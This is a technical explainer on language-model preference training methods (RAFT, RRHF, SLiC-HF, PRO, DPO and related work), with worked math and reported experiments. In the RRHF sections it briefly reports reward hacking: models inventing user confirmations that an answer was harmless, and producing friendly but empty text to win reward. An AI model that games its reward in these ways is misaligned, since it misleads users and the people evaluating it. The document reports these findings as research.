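To see where this leads on average, imagine an ideal round, after which the model produces each answer exactly as often as best-of-K sampling would. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the formula. Let F(y) be the probability that a single sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. For y to be the best of K samples, all of them must score no higher than y, and at least one must not score lower:

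π_K(y|x) = F(y)^K − F⁻(y)^K

In the example, 90% of samples score no higher than B and 70% score lower than B, so with K = 4 the probability of B becomes 0.9⁴ − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.42. A second ideal round raises each F to the power K again, so two rounds at K = 2 give the same result as one at K = 4. In general, t rounds at K give the same result as one round at K^t.

| Ideal rounds at K = 2 | Equivalent single K | A | B | C | D | Expected reward | KL |
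|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 1.08 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.81 | 1.68 |
| 6 | 64 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.29 |

With K = 4, RAFT has an expected reward of 1.08, the same as the best RLHF policy at β = 1, but its KL divergence is 0.59 instead of 0.54. The best possible policy with a divergence of 0.59 would have an expected reward of about 1.13. RAFT's is slightly lower here because it uses the order of the rewards and not their sizes.

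The two methods differ more when training is repeated. RLHF with β = 1 moves toward a fixed distribution, in which A has a probability of 0.43 and B has 0.31. Ideal RAFT without a penalty keeps raising A's probability toward 1.

The optional penalty can stop this, but the size of the rewards then matters again, and a large β can distort the ranking of the answers. After one ideal round at K = 4, D is so rare that β = 1 gives it an adjusted score of 1.75, above A's 0.76, so the next round would favor D, the worst answer. With β = 0.1, the largest value that Dong and colleagues tried for RAFT, the four answers are still ranked correctly.

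### How much a larger K can add

Beirami and colleagues proved that the usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-K sampling, log K − (K − 1)/K, is only an upper bound. In the example, the formula gives 0.64 for K = 4, slightly above the true 0.59, and 3.17 for K = 64, well above the true 2.29. The true divergence cannot exceed log(1/0.10) = 2.30, its value when the model always answers A, but the formula keeps growing with K.

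The formula is accurate when the same answer is unlikely to appear twice among the K samples. This is usually the case for long answers, but when asked a question like "What is the capital of France?", the model gives nearly the same reply each time. Published comparisons that relied on the formula therefore made best-of-K look somewhat worse than it is, because best-of-K achieved its rewards with less movement than the formula gave.

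The best of K samples can beat one ordinary sample at most K/(K + 1) of the time. If we draw K + 1 answers and set one aside as the opponent, each is equally likely to be the best when there are no ties, so the other K include the best answer with probability K/(K + 1). Ties can only lower the chance of winning. With K = 4 the limit is 80%, and the win rate in the running example is 78%, counting each tie as half a win. Beirami and colleagues also worked through examples in which best-of-K had nearly the highest win rate possible for its KL divergence.

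For the reward itself, Dong and colleagues give a bound. If rewards span a range of width B, then

average reward of best-of-K ≤ average reward of one sample + √((B²/2) · log K)

The bound is loose, allowing a gain of 2.5 at K = 4 in the running example, where the actual gain is 1.08. But it shows how quickly the benefit of extra samples can shrink, since going from 8 samples to 32 raises the bound by only 29%. This is the paper's argument for repeating the loop with a moderate K instead of running it once with a very large one.

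But real rounds fall far short of ideal ones. Before any RAFT training, picking the best of 8 answers from the SFT model gave an average reward of 2.48. After a full RAFT run with K = 8 and the same temperature, single answers to test prompts averaged 2.14. Such runs took 15 to 18 rounds, and 15 ideal rounds would equal picking the best of 35 trillion answers. One likely reason for the gap is that each round covers only 2,048 prompts, and what the model learns from them carries over only partly to others.

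### The 2023 comparison with PPO

Dong and colleagues tested RAFT on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. They first fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers in the dataset, then trained it further with either PPO or RAFT, using the same reward model for both. The table shows average scores from that reward model on 4,608 test prompts. The perplexity figures are for the dataset's preferred answers, and lower is better.

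| Model | Reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | −0.435 | 4.781 |
| After SFT | 0.772 | 3.781 |
| SFT, then PPO (β = 0.1) | 2.077 | 4.156 |
| SFT, then RAFT (K = 32) | 2.294 | 4.031 |

Both methods scored above the dataset's own preferred answers, which averaged 1.873. RAFT got a higher reward than PPO and worsened perplexity less. With β = 0.05, PPO's reward rose to about 2.16, but its perplexity worsened to 4.469. RAFT with K = 8 at the same temperature scored 2.143, so its lead in reward came from sampling more answers per prompt.

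GPT-4 and seven people then compared answers to 100 of the test prompts. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the people did not know which model had written which answer.

| RAFT (K = 32) against | GPT-4: win, lose, tie | People: win, lose, tie |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, β = 0.1 | 65, 32, 3 | 66, 14, 20 |
| PPO, β = 0.05 | 69, 28, 3 | 44, 32, 24 |
| RAFT, K = 8 | 48, 37, 15 | 40, 24, 36 |

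People clearly preferred RAFT to the more cautious PPO model. Against the other PPO model, the result was 44 wins to 32 on 100 prompts, a difference that could be due to chance. RAFT's answers were also 22% longer on average than the cautious PPO model's, which may have helped it with both kinds of judge.

A larger weakness of the comparison is that RAFT updated all the model's weights, while PPO did not. PPO ran out of memory on the team's eight 48-gigabyte processors, so they trained it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Part of RAFT's advantage may therefore come from updating more of the model. The experiment is good evidence that RAFT gets more out of limited hardware, but much weaker evidence that it is the better algorithm when memory is plentiful.

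RAFT was also faster, even though LoRA reduces the work in each PPO update. It took 5 hours with K = 8, about 6 with K = 16 and 7 with K = 32, while the fastest PPO run took 8.7. Quadrupling K added only about two hours, partly because the larger values needed only 10 to 12 rounds. In a separate set of runs at a lower temperature, each doubling of K raised the final reward by less than 0.08, from 2.180 with K = 8 to 2.251 with K = 16 and 2.329 with K = 32.

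The KL penalty made little difference to RAFT's perplexity. Raising the penalty coefficient β from 0 to 0.1 kept the model closer to its starting point but lowered the reward from 2.143 to 2.029. PPO depends on the penalty much more. The researchers report that without it, PPO's fluency and variety got significantly worse as the reward rose.

The answers can come from a different model than the one being trained. Dong and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-Neo, an older model with 2.7 billion parameters, on the best of its own answers, which raised its reward from −1.23 to 0.21. Fine-tuning it on LLaMA's best answers instead raised the reward to 0.74. Both runs used the same loss and reward model, so the whole difference came from which model generated the answers.

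### Other versions of the loop

The idea of training a model on its own best attempts is older than RAFT. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) applied it to the board game Hex and named it expert iteration. A neural network learns to imitate the choices of a slow expert, a tree search that simulates many possible continuations of the game. The network then steers the search toward promising moves, which makes the expert stronger for the next round. A search guided by a trained network won 97% of its games against an unguided search, while an unguided search with twice as many simulations won only 56%.

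RAFT replaces the tree search with best-of-K sampling and the rules of the game with a reward model. The second change is riskier because answers can score well by exploiting errors in the reward model, whereas the rules of Hex define winning exactly.

*STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the loop to reasoning. The model wrote out its reasoning for each question, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the reasoning that led to the known answer. With this method, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J scored 72.5% on a test of everyday knowledge, close to the 73.0% of a model 30 times larger that was fine-tuned to answer directly.

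Three variants followed RAFT in 2023. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine et al., 2023) used a learned reward for translation. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan et al., 2023) used a single round of sampling and training on grade-school math, a method it called rejection sampling fine-tuning. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes et al., 2023) adapted ReST to harder math and to code, where a program can check each answer, and named its version ReST^EM.

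| Method | Where the attempts come from | What the model trains on | Each round starts from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration | Tree search | The search's choice of moves | A new network |
| STaR | One attempt per question, and a second with a hint if the first fails | Reasoning that reaches the known answer | The pretrained model |
| RAFT | K samples per prompt | The highest-scoring sample | The latest model |
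| ReST | Many samples, plus the original data | Everything above a reward threshold, which rises in stages | The latest model |
| Rejection sampling for math | 100 samples per question | The original data and every distinct correct solution | The pretrained model, once |
| ReST^EM | 32 or 64 samples per problem | Up to 10 correct solutions | The pretrained model |

RAFT uses each batch of samples for one round of fine-tuning, whereas ReST uses it for several, raising the reward threshold each time. In German-to-English translation, four rounds of ReST on one batch raised the average reward from 70.9 to 77.8, and a second batch raised it to 83.1. PPO, with about as much training data as ReST had with one batch, reached 71.6. It also lost nearly 8 points on the translation measure BLEU, while ReST lost none. But human raters gave the best scores to models trained on just one batch. The later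 gains in reward probably came from over-optimization, and Gulcehre and colleagues suggest collecting new human judgements between batches to correct the reward model.

Using answers that can be checked removes that problem, but the model can still overfit. Singh and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2 models and found that a second round made coding performance worse, which they attribute to having only 2,342 training problems. On math, with 7,500 problems, three rounds brought accuracy to 41.9%. A single round with three times as many samples per problem reached 40.3%, so sampling again from an improved model helped somewhat. Starting each round from the pretrained model made little difference on the coding problems used for training, but substantially improved results on a different coding test.

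Singh and colleagues also fine-tuned two copies of the model on about 5,000 math problems, one with a human solution to each problem and the other with a correct solution the model had written. The copy trained on the model's own solutions did better. The researchers suggest that these solutions are closer to what the model would naturally write, so it has less to learn about style and can learn more about the mathematics.

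### Prompts without a good answer

Like GRPO, RAFT can only reinforce answers that the model samples. If all K answers to a prompt are bad, a reward model still ranks one of them first, and RAFT trains on it. If a program checks the answers instead, none pass and the prompt adds no training data. Zelikman and colleagues found that the basic loop stopped improving the model once it could solve no new training problems.

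To fix this, they showed the model the correct answers to questions it had failed and asked for reasoning that led to them. They then removed the hints and trained on the reasoning as if the model had found it unaided. This gives the model some practice on hard questions, but knowing the answer also lets it get there by bad reasoning. When Singh and colleagues tried the method in preliminary experiments, they got many more solutions with correct answers but faulty steps.

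Even when some samples pass, filtering with a checker leaves more training data for easy prompts than for hard ones. With 8 samples each, a problem the model solves 90% of the time yields about 7 correct solutions on average. A problem it solves 5% of the time yields 0.4 on average, and two times in three it yields none. ReST^EM keeps at most 10 solutions per problem, which reduces this imbalance but can't provide solutions to problems where every sample failed.

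*Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by varying the number of samples per prompt. The method estimates how often the model solves each prompt and how strongly its solutions would change the model, then divides a fixed number of samples among the prompts accordingly. On math problems, this made RAFT converge two to four times faster and improved its final accuracy. The same allocation helped GRPO, which has the same difficulty when every answer in a group fails.

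### A narrower range of answers

In the table of ideal rounds, B rises from 0.20 to 0.42 and then almost disappears, although it is a good answer. RAFT keeps only the best sampled answer for each prompt, so any answer that regularly ranks below a slightly better one will eventually vanish. This may be harmless for a factual question, but when people ask for a name or a plot, they all get the same suggestion.

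A model that repeats itself also supplies poor data for the next round. Yuan and colleagues saw this in their experiments on the GSM8K math problems, where they counted solutions as distinct if they used different equations or put them in a different order:

| Model | Accuracy after SFT | After rejection sampling | Correct samples per 100 | Distinct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 35.9% | 41.7% | 53.3 | 5.25 |
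| LLaMA 13B | 43.0% | 49.1% | 62.5 | 5.26 |
| LLaMA 33B | 54.6% | 54.5% | 88.7 | 2.78 |

The largest model produced the most correct samples but gained nothing from training on them, because most repeated the same few solutions. When trained on the pooled distinct solutions of several models, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA reached 49.3%. So variety in training data can matter more than the number of correct answers.

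Dong and colleagues also measured variety and found little loss. At a temperature of 1.0, the RAFT model's vocabulary was slightly more varied than the SFT model's, and at 0.7 slightly less varied. However, these measures count different words and word pairs across all the answers, so a model could score well and still answer the same question identically every time.

Singh and colleagues used a more direct test. They sampled many solutions to each problem and checked whether at least one was correct. If training had only made the model produce its most likely solution more often, the original model should have caught up as the number of samples grew. The trained model stayed ahead at every number they tried, though its lead was usually largest with a single sample. With the most common of 64 sampled answers, the trained model scored 48.8% on the math test, compared with 44.0% for the original.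 A few rounds of training can therefore make a model more reliable without reducing the variety of its solutions, at least when each round restarts from the pretrained model and keeps several solutions to each problem, neither of which RAFT does as Dong and colleagues designed it.

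## RRHF: training the model to rank answers

Like RAFT, RRHF trains on the best of several answers to a prompt, but it keeps the others and trains the model to give better answers higher probability than worse ones. Standard RRHF collects the answers before training starts, so only one model has to be in memory during training.

### The loss

Each prompt comes with a list of answers, which can come from the model itself, other models or people. A reward model or human judges put them in order. The model in training then gives each answer a score of its own, the average log-probability per token:

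p_i = log π(y_i|x) / |y_i|

Here |y_i| is the number of tokens in the answer. Dividing by it stops long answers from scoring worse just for being long. If the log-probability averages −0.23 per token, a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.10 and a twenty-token answer has a probability of 0.01, but both get the same p.

Yuan and colleagues compare these scores for every pair in the list and add the SFT loss on the best answer:

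L_RRHF = Σ max(0, p_worse − p_better) − log π(y_best|x)

A pair adds nothing to the sum if the model already scores the better answer at least as high as the worse one. Otherwise it adds the difference between the two scores. As in RAFT without a KL penalty, only the order of the rewards matters.

Suppose the list contains all four answers from the running example, each ten tokens long. All six pairs are in the wrong order, and their differences add up to a ranking loss of 0.456. The SFT loss on A is 2.30. A gradient step of size 1 has these effects:

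| Answer | Probability before | p | Logit change from ranking | Logit change from SFT | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | −0.230 | +0.3 | +0.9 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.20 | −0.161 | +0.1 | −0.2 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.30 | −0.120 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.22 |
| D | 0.40 | −0.092 | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0.22 |

The expected reward rises to 0.71, compared with 0.43 after the same step with SFT alone. The ranking term helps B, the second-best answer, and pushes D down because it is bad, not just because it is common. But the term is fairly weak, and it gets weaker for longer answers because, in the loss as written in the paper, the SFT term sums over tokens while the ranking term averages over them. At 100 tokens, the ranking changes in the table would be a tenth as large.

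The ranking term also falls to zero as soon as the order is right, because the loss has no margin, meaning no minimum gap that the better answer must reach. Even a model that gave all four answers a probability of 0.25 would have a ranking loss of zero, with an expected reward of only 0.5. From there, the SFT term alone would push A's probability toward 1, and the loss has no reference model to limit the change. In this example, RRHF ends up with the same result as SFT on A if training goes on long enough. Ranking still changes the model's probabilities along the way, which matters in practice because real training stops early, after three epochs in the case of Yuan and colleagues.

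### A loss from summarization research

The ranking loss comes from work on summarizing news articles. In *BRIO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) used it to teach a model which of two summaries is better, which SFT on a single reference summary doesn't teach. When BART, a standard summarization model, wrote several summaries of an article, it gave the best one a higher probability than the worst only 54.8% of the time. Training with a ranking loss as well as SFT raised this to 79.6%. It also raised the model's summaries from 44.3 to 47.8 on ROUGE-1, another word-overlap score.

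BRIO ranks summaries by their ROUGE scores, but Yuan and colleagues used a reward model instead. They also dropped BRIO's margin, which grows with the distance between two summaries in the ranking, because they got good results without it and tuning it takes time. BRIO worked best with a weight of 100 on the ranking loss, but weights of 10 and 100 made RRHF worse in early tests, so RRHF adds the two loss terms without weighting them.

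The SFT term is essential. When Liu and colleagues trained on the ranking loss alone, the model could still choose between summaries but could no longer write them. The ranking loss only compares the answers in the list, so a model can rank them correctly while giving all of them tiny probabilities.

### How RRHF compared with PPO

Yuan and colleagues tested RRHF on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, mainly with the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca. In most runs, each list had four answers from the starting model and two from the dataset. They generated the model's answers by random sampling or by diverse beam search, which looks for several likely answers that differ from one another.

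| Answers from | Average reward |
|---|---|
| The dataset (preferred answers) | −1.24 |
| Alpaca | −1.18 |
| Alpaca after PPO | −1.03 |
| Alpaca after RRHF, diverse beam search | −1.03 |
| Alpaca, best of 4 samples | −0.97 |
| Alpaca after RRHF, random sampling | −0.96 |

RRHF did as well as PPO or slightly better, and with random sampling it matched best-of-4 while generating only one answer per prompt. The PPO runs used a software library's settings for a different 6-billion-parameter model, though, so PPO might have done better with careful tuning. The result also depended on the starting model. Starting from the original LLaMA, RRHF earned more reward than PPO (−1.34 against −1.62), but its text was less fluent (GPT-2 perplexity of 67 against 43).

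Human judges saw no real difference between RRHF and PPO. In 100 comparisons, RRHF won 27, tied 48 and lost 25. Against the dataset's preferred answers, it won 59, tied 30 and lost 11. The judges agreed with each other on only 57.7% of pairs, so the test could have missed a modest difference between RRHF and PPO.

The researchers tested the ranking term by removing it and training only on the best answer in each list. The reward fell from −1.03 to −1.14. Since Alpaca started at −1.18, ranking accounted for most of the improvement. This is evidence that discarding the other answers, as RAFT does, lowers the reward, but the test used one round of sampling and RAFT normally runs for many.

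### The best answer as a ceiling

The trained model's reward usually ended up just below the average reward of the best answer in each training list:

| Starting model | Answers in the list | Average answer | Best answer | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | The dataset's two | −1.50 | −1.28 | −1.31 |
| Alpaca | The dataset's two | −1.50 | −1.28 | −1.31 |
| LLaMA | Its own four and the dataset's two | −2.18 | −1.27 | −1.34 |
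| Alpaca | Its own four and the dataset's two | −1.30 | −0.95 | −1.02 |
| Alpaca, second round | Four new ones and the dataset's two | −1.13 | −0.77 | −0.96 |
| Alpaca, third round | Four new ones and the dataset's two | −1.05 | −0.65 | −0.94 |

Yuan and colleagues describe RRHF as training a model to do best-of-n sampling. LLaMA and Alpaca reached the same reward when trained on the same two answers to each prompt, so in that test the source of the answers mattered more than the starting model.

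In later rounds, the best answers kept improving but the trained model hardly did. Some models had learned to add an invented exchange in which the user confirms that the answer was harmless and helpful, and the reward model scored these exchanges highly. The researchers cut them from the test answers but not from the training lists, which explains part of the gap.

### Sampling during training

A fixed list of answers limits both how much a model can improve and how much it can exploit the reward model. Yuan and colleagues removed this limit by having the model write new answers during training. Every 32 steps, they updated the version that wrote the answers. The average reward quickly rose to 0.34, far above any score in the tables, but perplexity worsened from about 15 to 64. The model had learned to produce friendly but empty text, thanking the user and offering more help without answering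 the question.

Subtracting a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 from the reward fixed most of this. The reward was −0.86, still better than with PPO or standard RRHF, and perplexity was 20. But this version loses most of RRHF's simplicity compared with PPO because it needs a reward model and a reference model during training. Sampling during training also took about 30 hours instead of 4 to 6.

Perplexity doesn't always reveal the problem. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2 to complete film reviews, with a classifier rewarding positive ones. With new samples and no KL penalty, the reward reached 0.99 out of 1 while perplexity stayed at 32. The model was ending different reviews with the same sentence, "It's a great film and I highly recommend it to anyone," which didn't raise perplexity because it is fluent.

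### Wombat

Yuan and colleagues trained the chatbot Wombat on lists of five answers, two of them written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT also rated each answer from 1 to 5 for relevance, correctness, coherence and safety, and the sum of these ratings served as the reward. The ratings were usable for 46,000 of the 52,000 prompts in Alpaca's dataset. Training Wombat, starting from the Alpaca model, took four hours on eight processors.

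ChatGPT graded its own answers along with those of weaker models, so its answers probably came first in many lists. The SFT term would then have trained Wombat to copy them. The resulting model was fluent but unreliable. When asked to help a six-year-old work out 6 + 7 without giving the answer directly, Wombat gave the answer immediately. It then said it would start from 6, but counted up from 1.

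### SLiC-HF: pairs with a margin

A month after RRHF, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, applied a similar loss to human preferences at Google:

L_SLiC-HF = max(0, δ − log π(y_chosen|x) + log π(y_rejected|x)) − λ log π(y_target|x)

It uses one pair at a time, includes a margin δ, and does not divide by length. The target in the last term is a reference answer or the best sample. With δ = 1, the value they used, the loss keeps raising A's probability relative to D's until A is e (about 2.7) times as likely, whereas RRHF's ranking term stops when they are equally likely.

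The researchers tested SLiC-HF on summaries of Reddit posts. They sampled eight summaries per post from a 770-million-parameter model and ordered them with a separate ranking model. Fine-tuning on the best of the eight produced summaries that the ranking model preferred to human-written references 65% of the time. SLiC-HF, trained on pairs drawn from the same samples, reached 86%. When people chose among four summaries of each post, they picked SLiC-HF's 73% of the time and the one from best-of-eight fine-tuning 5% of the time. SLiC-HF's summaries were about a third longer than those from best-of-eight fine-tuning, but people also rated them higher when comparing summaries of similar length. These results are stronger evidence that rejected answers are useful than RRHF's own ablation is.

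People also preferred SLiC-HF, by 66% to 34%, to a 6-billion-parameter PPO model that Stiennon and colleagues trained. After accounting for length, the two were about equal. SLiC-HF needs a quarter of PPO's memory for model weights because the scoring happens before training.

A simpler version trained the model directly on human comparisons of other models' summaries, but the model's own summaries kept getting longer. Zhao and colleagues suspect this happened because the other models' summaries were too unlike its own. Not dividing by length may also have contributed.

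### PRO: one loss for the whole list

RRHF accepts a list of any length but splits it into pairs. Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, proposed PRO, which treats the ranking as a series of choices. It compares the best answer with the entire list, then removes it and compares the second-best with the rest, and so on:

L_PRO = −Σ_k log [exp(p_k) / (exp(p_k) + exp(p_{k+1}) + … + exp(p_n))]

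This has the same form as the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings. In the running example, the three choices have probabilities of 0.23, 0.32 and 0.49, so the loss is 3.31. If all four answers were equally likely, the loss would still be 3.18, and training would continue to push their probabilities apart. PRO also adds an SFT term, and it can use the reward gaps to penalize a nearly equal answer less than a bad one.

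Song and colleagues compared several methods on LLaMA 7B, using one reward model to order the answers and another to score the results from 0 to 100:

| Answers per prompt | SFT on the best answer | RRHF | DPO | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two from the dataset | 48.8 | 52.3 | 52.8 | 55.4 |
| Two, plus one from Alpaca | 57.7 | 55.4 | 59.3 | 58.7 |
| Two, plus one from ChatGPT | 63.8 | 63.1 | 64.1 | 68.0 |

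RRHF beat a model fine-tuned on the best answer (SFT) when there were two answers to rank, but not when there were more, which contradicts RRHF's original ablation. Song and colleagues attribute this to RRHF's reliance on pairs. But PRO was also 3 points ahead of RRHF with two answers, when there is only one pair to compare, so other differences must matter too. One candidate is the SFT term, which PRO weighted at only 0.05 in that test.

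Their experiments with longer lists are better evidence that variety helps. PRO did better when they added one answer from Alpaca and one from Curie, a weaker model, to each pair than when they added two from Alpaca. A bad answer can be useful in a ranking because it shows the model what to avoid.

### What became of ranking losses

In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) retested the 2023 methods on newer models. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred each model's answers to its own on AlpacaEval 2's 805 instructions, adjusted for answer length.

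| Starting model | Before | RRHF | SLiC-HF | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SFT only | 8.4% | 11.6% | 10.9% | 15.1% | 21.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.1% | 25.3% | 24.1% | 26.8% | 32.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, SFT only | 6.2% | 12.1% | 12.3% | 18.2% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 26.0% | 31.3% | 26.9% | 40.3% | 44.7% |

RRHF improved every model but trailed DPO each time. The test gave every method only pairs of answers, so RRHF could not benefit from longer lists. SimPO, which performed best, scores answers as RRHF does, by average log-probability with no reference model, but it adds a margin, uses a smooth logistic loss and drops the SFT term. On the first Mistral model, removing the margin lowered SimPO's result from 21.5% to 16.8%, and removing the division by length lowered it to 11.9% and produced long, repetitive answers. Meng and colleagues found that a low learning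 rate and varied data kept SimPO fairly close to its starting model, though they warn that reward hacking remains possible without a reference model.

A year later, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, went back to a loss even closer to RRHF's:

L_RePO = max(0, γ − (p_chosen − p_rejected))

With γ = 0, this is RRHF's ranking term for one pair. At γ = 0.4, a ten-token answer must become about 55 (e⁴) times as likely as a rejected answer of the same length before the pair stops contributing to the loss. Wu and colleagues found that raising γ from zero improved results at first, but making it too large worsened them. With a suitable γ, RePO slightly outperformed SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four of their setups, so the margin that Yuan and colleagues left out to avoid tuning it was probably worth including.

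Losses over whole lists became a minor line of research. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) covers RRHF, SLiC-HF and PRO briefly as background and organizes the field around DPO's loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model in full and mentions Plackett-Luce as an extension for rankings. In summarization, *BRIDO* (2025) kept BRIO's approach but ranked candidate summaries by their similarity to each other to reduce made-up content.

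Reinforcement learning still uses the idea of comparing several answers to the same prompt. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) puts GRPO in the same category as RRHF and PRO because GRPO evaluates each answer against the rest of its group. Unlike RRHF, GRPO uses the size of the differences between rewards and samples new answers throughout training.

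## DPO: training on preference pairs without a reward model

Like RRHF and SLiC-HF, DPO trains the policy directly on better and worse answers, but Rafailov and colleagues derived its loss from the RLHF objective. In theory, minimizing this loss gives the same policy as fitting a reward model to the comparisons and then optimizing against it perfectly. DPO needs no separate reward model and samples no answers during training.

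### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the formula for the best possible RLHF policy, π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). RLHF starts with a reward and looks for the policy. DPO uses the formula in reverse, solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

So if we know a policy is optimal, we can work out the reward it is optimal for, except for the term with Z(x), which nobody can compute for a real model. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels:

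P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β log [π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log [π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)])

This predicts people's choices from the policy alone. The last step is maximum likelihood, which means finding the policy that makes the observed choices as probable as possible. Putting the policy in training in place of π* and taking the negative logarithm gives the loss for one pair:

L_DPO = −log σ(β log [π(y_chosen|x) / π_ref(y_chosen|x)] − β log [π(y_rejected|x) / π_ref(y_rejected|x)])

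This is the loss for training a reward model, with the *implicit reward*, β log(π/π_ref), in place of the reward model's score. The implicit reward is positive for answers that are more likely under the model being trained than under the reference model, and negative for answers that are less likely.

Rafailov and colleagues proved that the substitution can represent any set of preferences that a reward model could express, provided the reference model gives every answer some probability. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) showed that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum even if people's choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, as long as the reward model's loss has a finite minimum. Both results are about exact optima, which real training doesn't reach.

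### The implicit reward in the running example

At the RLHF optimum for β = 1, the four answers have these implicit rewards:

| Answer | True reward | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 1.45 |
| B | 1 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| C | 0 | 0.30 | 0.17 | −0.55 |
| D | −1 | 0.40 | 0.09 | −1.55 |

Each implicit reward is 0.55 below the true one. The missing 0.55 is log Z, and it makes no difference to any comparison.

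Suppose a person prefers A to D. When training starts, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Every pair starts at this value. At the RLHF optimum, the implicit rewards of A and D differ by 3, the same as their true rewards, and the loss is 0.05.

If every comparison in the data favors A, though, a larger gap always lowers the loss further, as with a reward model.

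### What one update does

A gradient step moves the model's parameters in this direction:

β · σ(r̂_rejected − r̂_chosen) · [∇ log π(y_chosen|x) − ∇ log π(y_rejected|x)]

Here r̂ is the implicit reward and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. The part in square brackets raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The σ term weights each pair by the probability, under the implicit reward, that the rejected answer is preferred. This weight is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.05 when the chosen answer's implicit reward is higher by 3, and 0.95 when the rejected answer's is higher by 3. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order.

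In the running example, one step of size 1 on the pair A over D has these effects:

| Answer | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| B | 0 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| C | 0 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| D | −0.5 | 0.40 | 0.27 |

The loss falls to 0.31. B and C each gain about 10%, because the probability taken from D must go to the other responses and this pair contains no information about B or C. If training continued on this pair alone until the gap reached 3, the expected reward would be 0.97 instead of the optimal 1.08. The model needs other pairs to learn that B is better than C.

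The weight also keeps training stable. Without it, the update would push down the rejected answer just as hard even after that answer had become very unlikely. Rafailov and colleagues tried this simpler method, called unlikelihood training, on summarizing Reddit posts, and the model produced little except repetitions of the word "when".

### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO and simpler baselines on three tasks, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. They hardly tuned DPO's β.

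In the first task, GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters, had to complete film reviews positively. The researchers sampled four completions for each of 25,000 openings and formed six pairs from each set of four. A sentiment classifier's scores served as the true reward and determined which completion in each pair was better. In 22 training runs across the different methods, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It outperformed even the PPO runs that used the classifier's scores directly. Those runs had better information about the reward than DPO did, so PPO must have optimized it less effectively.

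The second task was summarizing Reddit posts with GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. The human comparisons came from Stiennon and colleagues' earlier project and covered summaries from a different SFT model. GPT-4 compared each new summary with one written by a person. It preferred DPO's 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, both at sampling temperature 0. At high temperatures, PPO could do as badly as the untuned GPT-J, while DPO's performance dropped much less. SFT on the chosen summaries alone gave no significant improvement over the starting model.

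When people compared the two methods, they preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. With 272 responses, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so the lead is probably real but could be small. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 54% of the time when its prompt mentioned conciseness, but only 47% of the time when it didn't. The paper's main results use the first prompt because it led to choices closer to people's.

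On news articles, which neither model had seen in this training, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26%. This was early evidence that DPO can carry over to new kinds of prompt, even without the extra unlabeled posts that PPO trained on.

The third task was dialogue, using Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data and the open model Pythia-2.8B. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on the chosen responses and then applied DPO. In GPT-4 evaluations, DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the dataset's chosen responses, and it did about as well as using a reward model to pick the best of 128 samples.

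DPO was not properly compared with PPO on this task. The researchers tried a publicly available PPO model but could not get it to beat the untuned Pythia, so they used best-of-128 as a rough substitute for PPO. GPT-4 was also lenient about factual errors when judging answers. It preferred a DPO answer that dated the Civil Rights Movement from the 1950s to the 1980s and listed the movement among its own causes.

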